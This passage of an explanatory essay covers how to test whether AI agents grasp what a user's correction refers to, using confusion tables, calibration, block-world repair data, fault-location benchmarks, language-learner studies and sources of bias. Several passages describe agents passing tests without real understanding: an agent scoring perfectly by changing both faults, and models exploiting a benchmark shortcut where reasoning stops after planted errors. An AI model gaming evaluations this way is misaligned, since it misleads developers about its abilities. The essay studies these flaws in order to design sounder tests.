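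The same design works for a robot. It could replay a recorded movement in which it tilts a cup and later passes close to a laptop, while a person says "careful" during one of these two actions.

The new task should give the agent a chance to repeat either fault. Suppose it has to write to a different customer:

| The new email | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Calmer but still long | The agent acted on tone |
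| Shorter but still gushing | The agent acted on length |
| Calmer and shorter | The agent changed both, perhaps without choosing between them |
| Gushing and long | The agent couldn't make the change, rejected it, or applied it only to the first email |

An agent that always writes a calmer and shorter email would get a perfect score on a test that counts only whether the intended fault is gone, even though the user asked for only one of those two changes. The developer also needs to compare the new email with one the agent writes without any correction, in case the new email would have been shorter anyway.

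The developer should first check that an editor can fix each of the two faults without fixing the other, since cutting the gushing sentences from an email also makes it shorter. The agent should also be free to ask which fault the correction refers to. Asking is probably the best response when there is no cue, and a test that forces a guess would hide which agents would have asked.

### Which mistakes, and how confidently

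Suppose the developer runs the test with 50 corrections about tone and 50 about length, and an agent gives these answers:

| What the user meant | Agent says tone | Agent says length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Length | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

This is a *confusion table*. The agent is right 40 + 30 = 70 times, so its accuracy is 70%. But it recognises 80% of tone corrections and only 60% of length corrections. It answers "tone" 60 times, although only 50 corrections were about tone. In 20 of its 30 mistakes, it takes a length correction to be about tone, for example by making emails politer when the user asked for shorter ones.

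With 50 corrections of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between 80% and 60% runs from about 2 to 38 points. The agent probably leans towards tone, but we can't tell by how much.

The lean may be sensible if most real complaints are about tone. If 90% of them are, the agent would be right 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78% of the time, rather than 70%, but an agent that always answered "tone" would be right 90% of the time. A developer should report accuracy alongside that of the best fixed answer, and keep the confusion table, which doesn't depend on how common each complaint is.

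The test should also record how confident the agent is. An agent is *calibrated* if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The same 100 answers might divide like this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| 55% | 60 | 40 | 67% |

The agent is overconfident by 20 points when its confidence is high and underconfident by about 12 when its confidence is low. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers, is 15 points. Combining the two groups hides this because the errors nearly cancel, giving an average confidence of 71% and an accuracy of 70%.

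Overconfidence can lead an agent to act when it should ask. With the penalties from the coffee example, an agent that is 95% sure acts without asking. If it is right only 75% of the time, its actual expected loss is 2.5, compared with 1 for asking.

The trials without a cue also help check calibration, because the correct confidence on them is known to be 50%. An agent that reports 90% on those trials is overconfident. But calibration can't replace accuracy, because an agent that guesses and reports 50% on every trial would be perfectly calibrated without using any of the cues.

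### People and models in a block world

An existing benchmark comes close to part of this design. In *Repairs in a Block World*, Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi (2024) collected 795 short dialogues in which online workers told a simulated robot which of ten unmarked blocks to move and where to put it. The robot pointed at its choice, and the worker corrected the robot if the choice was wrong. These corrections are third-position repairs, like Annie's when she said she meant the roads. Many of them, such as "the block to the right", make sense only if you know where the robot was wrongly pointing.

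To test how well people understand the corrections, the researchers had 22 participants read the dialogues and take the robot's place. They then gave the same examples to GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, and to two smaller models they had fine-tuned on it. All three models work with both images and text. A random choice of block would be right 10% of the time.

| | Right block after the instruction | Right block after a correction | Average distance from the right place after a correction |
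|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68% | 75% | 2.77 blocks |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 50% | 2.58 blocks |
| LLaVA, fine-tuned | 16% | 60% | 4.82 blocks |
| Idefics2, fine-tuned | 21% | 43% | 5.80 blocks |

People were clearly better at choosing the right block. GPT-4o came slightly closer to the right place, but the difference was small compared with how much the distances varied. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may choose blocks as well as people do.

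People still chose the wrong block a quarter of the time after a correction. Some of the corrections may have been unclear. The robot used to collect them always fixed its mistake, whatever the worker had written, so workers never found out when their words were too vague. A model that scores below 100% may therefore be failing on corrections that nobody could interpret.

People and models also had trouble with different examples. When both people who read an example chose the right block, GPT-4o did so only 45% of the time. When both people were wrong, GPT-4o was right 16% of the time and LLaVA was right 25% of the time. An agent could therefore match people's average score and still misread corrections that its user finds obvious.

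The researchers found that their training method was one cause of the models' mistakes. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to predict the whole dialogue, including the robot's wrong choice. When they trained the models to predict only the final answer, accuracy after a correction rose from 44% to 54% for LLaVA and from 26% to 47% for Idefics2 on the full test set.

The benchmark has a known target because the workers were describing a particular block and place. But it treats the block and the place as separate tasks, so a model never has to work out which of the two a correction is about. The mistake in the dialogue is also the robot's rather than the model's. The test ends after one choice, so it can't show whether the model would apply the correction to a later instruction.

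### Finding a fault when nobody has complained

Much more work has gone into testing whether a model can find a mistake. On ProcessBench, a model has to identify the first wrong step of a solution or indicate that there isn't one. The test covers only the first because it is hard to say whether a later step is wrong when it correctly uses a wrong result, as *LSR-Ben* (2026) explains for a similar benchmark.

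*Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes how the score works. It is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy with an error × accuracy without) / (accuracy with an error + accuracy without)

The F1 score penalises a model that rarely finds fault. On the hardest set of problems, one 72-billion-parameter model accepted 96.3% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 19.0% of the incorrect ones. The ordinary average of the two figures is 57.7%, but the F1 score is 31.7%.

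In a November 2026 comparison, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (*GPRM*) report an average F1 of 61.9% for GPT-4o and 75.8% for their own 14-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, has the highest score in their table, 87.9%. The table does not include the strongest current models, which probably do better.

Finding the mistake is harder in long records of agents at work. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of failed attempts by 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. A model must name the agent at fault and the decisive step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines that step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the attempt succeed. Its method first maps which steps use the results of which others, then traces the failure back through the map.

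In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested recent models that had only the record and a prompt. The table gives the best score in each column, so its scores may come from different models.

| Test on Who&When | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Best method in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Recent models, records averaging 9 steps | 66.7% | 52.4% |
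| Recent models, records averaging 29 steps | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| DeFA, all 184 records | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The recent models include GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. All the scores on the longer records are multiples of 1/28, which suggests a test set of 28 records. Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in identifying the decisive step (39.3% to 35.7%) would then be a single record. Progress since 2025 is much larger than that, but even the best method still misses the decisive step nearly half the time.

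A model can score well on such a test without understanding the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examines customer-service agents that usually fail by giving up. On three sets of these failures, a rule that always names the last step was right between 67% and 96% of the time, because that is usually where the agent gave up. Similarly, a model that always answers "tone" would score well on a test where most complaints are about tone.

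Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found a less obvious shortcut in Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose creators planted an error in each record. In all but one of a group of 311 records, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error. Models trained on these records found the error at least 99.7% of the time. When the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error, these models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. Models without this training lost at most 9 points, so the shortcut mainly affects models that learn from the benchmark.

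Planted errors can also change which method looks best. On another benchmark, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time and can't compare it with the rest of the record.

| Kind of error | Classifier that reads one turn | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted (108) | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Natural (55) | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All (163) | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The tie depends entirely on the mix of errors. The known-target test also uses planted faults, so a developer should include some behaviours that an agent got wrong on its own.

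Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would not show that an agent can tell which behaviour a correction refers to, because none of them includes a speaker's correction. The correct answer for a ProcessBench solution is the same whatever a user says about it. An agent that could list every fault in the customer email would find both the tone and the length, but it would still have to guess which one "This is a bit much" refers to.

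A speaker may also be referring to something other than the first mistake. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the step that introduces an error from the step where it becomes visible. In the shop problem from an earlier section, the model wrongly added 42 and 30 and gave a bill of £72. If the customer says "That's not what I owe", the model has to attribute the complaint to the bill before it can trace the error back to the addition. Fault-location benchmarks test only the second of these tasks.

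### How often language learners get it right

Research on language teaching shows that people often don't know what a correction is about. Mackey, Gass and McDonough (2000), in *How Do Learners Perceive Interactional Feedback?*, studied ten learners of English and seven learners of Italian. Each learner described a picture to an interviewer who had a similar one, and together they looked for the differences. The interviewer responded to mistakes as they came up, usually by asking what the learner meant or by repeating the sentence correctly. Straight afterwards, the learner watched a video of the conversation and said what they had been thinking at each of these moments.

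The researchers compared the learners' comments with the type of mistake that had prompted each correction. The table shows how often the two matched.

| Correction about | Learners of English | Learners of Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 13% of 53 | 24% of 25 |
| Pronunciation | 60% of 47 | 21% of 14 |
| Vocabulary | 83% of 12 | 66% of 38 |

Overall, the learners identified the subject of about 42% of these corrections. Learners of English thought 38% of the grammar corrections were about the meaning of what they had said, and reported nothing about another 21%. Learners of Italian most often thought grammar corrections were about vocabulary.

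The 83% for vocabulary is less impressive given the other answers in the confusion table. Learners of English thought a correction was about vocabulary 29 times, but were right only 10 times.

The form of the correction may explain much of the difference between grammar and the rest. For the learners of English, three quarters of the repeated sentences corrected grammar, while most of the requests for clarification were about pronunciation. A repeated sentence is easy to mistake for agreement. When one learner said "It have mixed colors", the interviewer answered "It has mixed colors." The learner later recalled thinking "nothing, she just repeat what I said". Grammar mistakes also rarely made a sentence hard to understand, so learners had less reason to notice them.

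The study also compared what learners of English reported with what they did next:

| | Identified the subject of the correction | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Changed what they had said | 38 | 20 |
| Did not change it | 6 | 48 |

In about a third of the cases where learners changed their words, their comments didn't match the correction. Some learners may just have copied the interviewer. A teacher who heard only the improved sentence would have thought the correction had worked.

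These figures are a rough baseline at best. The study had only 17 learners, all beginners or just above. The researchers worked out the subject of each correction from the recording rather than relying on the interviewers to say what they had meant. The learners described what they had been thinking, which isn't quite the same as saying what the correction was about. The low scores aren't peculiar to one study, though. Mackey and colleagues mention an earlier study by Roberts (1995), in which three students watched a video of their own Japanese class and marked the corrections they noticed. They identified the error behind only 16% to 25% of the corrections that the researcher had found.

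Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that chatbot users often repeat or rephrase their request, which is close to the kind of correction that the learners missed most. An agent would have an easier task than the learners if users stated their complaints openly instead.

### What can distort the results

Most of the tests in earlier sections used simulated people, which is cheap and gives every correction a known target. But an agent may learn the simulator's habits. Naagarajan and Streif measured this with a monitor that reads the text of a conversation to detect failures by a customer-service agent. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the monitor scored 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when a different model did. The score of a monitor that used the agent's internal states hardly changed, from 0.781 to 0.810. Developers who use simulated users should therefore try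 more than one simulator and check a sample of the results with people.

A language model that grades the answers can add its own bias. In the email test, a program can count words, but the model has to judge the tone. Suppose an agent correctly interprets 80% of each kind of correction, and the judge wrongly reports a change of tone in a quarter of the emails that the agent only shortened. Of the 50 corrections about length, the agent gets 40 right, and the judge records 10 of those as changes of tone. The results will show 30 read as length and 20 as tone, as in the confusion table above, although the agent has no bias. To catch this, the developer can test the judge on emails in which an editor has changed only the length or only the tone.

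A judge that reads the record well can also score low because it uses a different definition from the people who wrote the labels. Naagarajan and Streif's judge tended to pick an early cause of the failure, while the labels named the point where the agent gave up. After they explained this convention to the judge, its accuracy rose to 85% on one set of failures but only 31% on another. They concluded that most of its errors came from the mismatch in definitions.

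Sometimes no single step is the right one to blame for a failure. Of the 596 failures that Naagarajan and Streif checked by replaying them, only 11.1% had a step confirmed to have made success impossible. They also report that 81.1% of the records in another benchmark contained more than one error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues against forcing such cases into one label. Its benchmark keeps the different steps that annotators blamed, along with their reasons.

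Speakers can be undecided about what they want corrected. Someone who says "This is a bit much" may dislike the whole email without having thought about why. The known-target test fixes the target in advance, so it can't show how an agent handles an undecided user. For real corrections, the developer could ask users what they meant before they see the agent's response, since a good revision may persuade them that they had meant that all along. Users should be able to answer "both" or "I'm not sure". If 60% of people in the same situation mean tone and 40% mean length, an agent that gives tone a probability of 0.6 has understood the correction as well as anyone could.

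The last problem is that what an agent says about a correction may not match what it does, as with the learners who improved a sentence for the wrong reason. Zheng and colleagues looked for a similar gap inside language models. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to pick out the decisive step in the shorter Who&When records. With a small Qwen model, the probe was right 47.6% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. When they strengthened the link between the parts of the network that attend to that step and the parts that produce the answer, the accuracy of the model's answers rose to 30.2%.

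They conclude that the models have information about the fault that they don't express. That is plausible, but the probe had learned from labelled failures and the prompted model hadn't. The probe may also have learned shortcuts. A similar probe that Xu and Gao tested found 77.8% of planted errors but only 30.9% of natural ones.

A developer can test more directly whether an agent's stated attribution guides its behaviour. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) checks whether changing an important step in a model's reasoning also changes its answer, and the same method works for attributions. Suppose the agent writes in its notes that the user dislikes the tone, and then produces a calmer email. The developer can change "tone" to "length" in the notes and let the agent continue. If it now writes a shorter email that still gushes, the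 stated attribution was guiding its behaviour. If it writes the same calmer email as before, something other than the stated attribution was guiding it.
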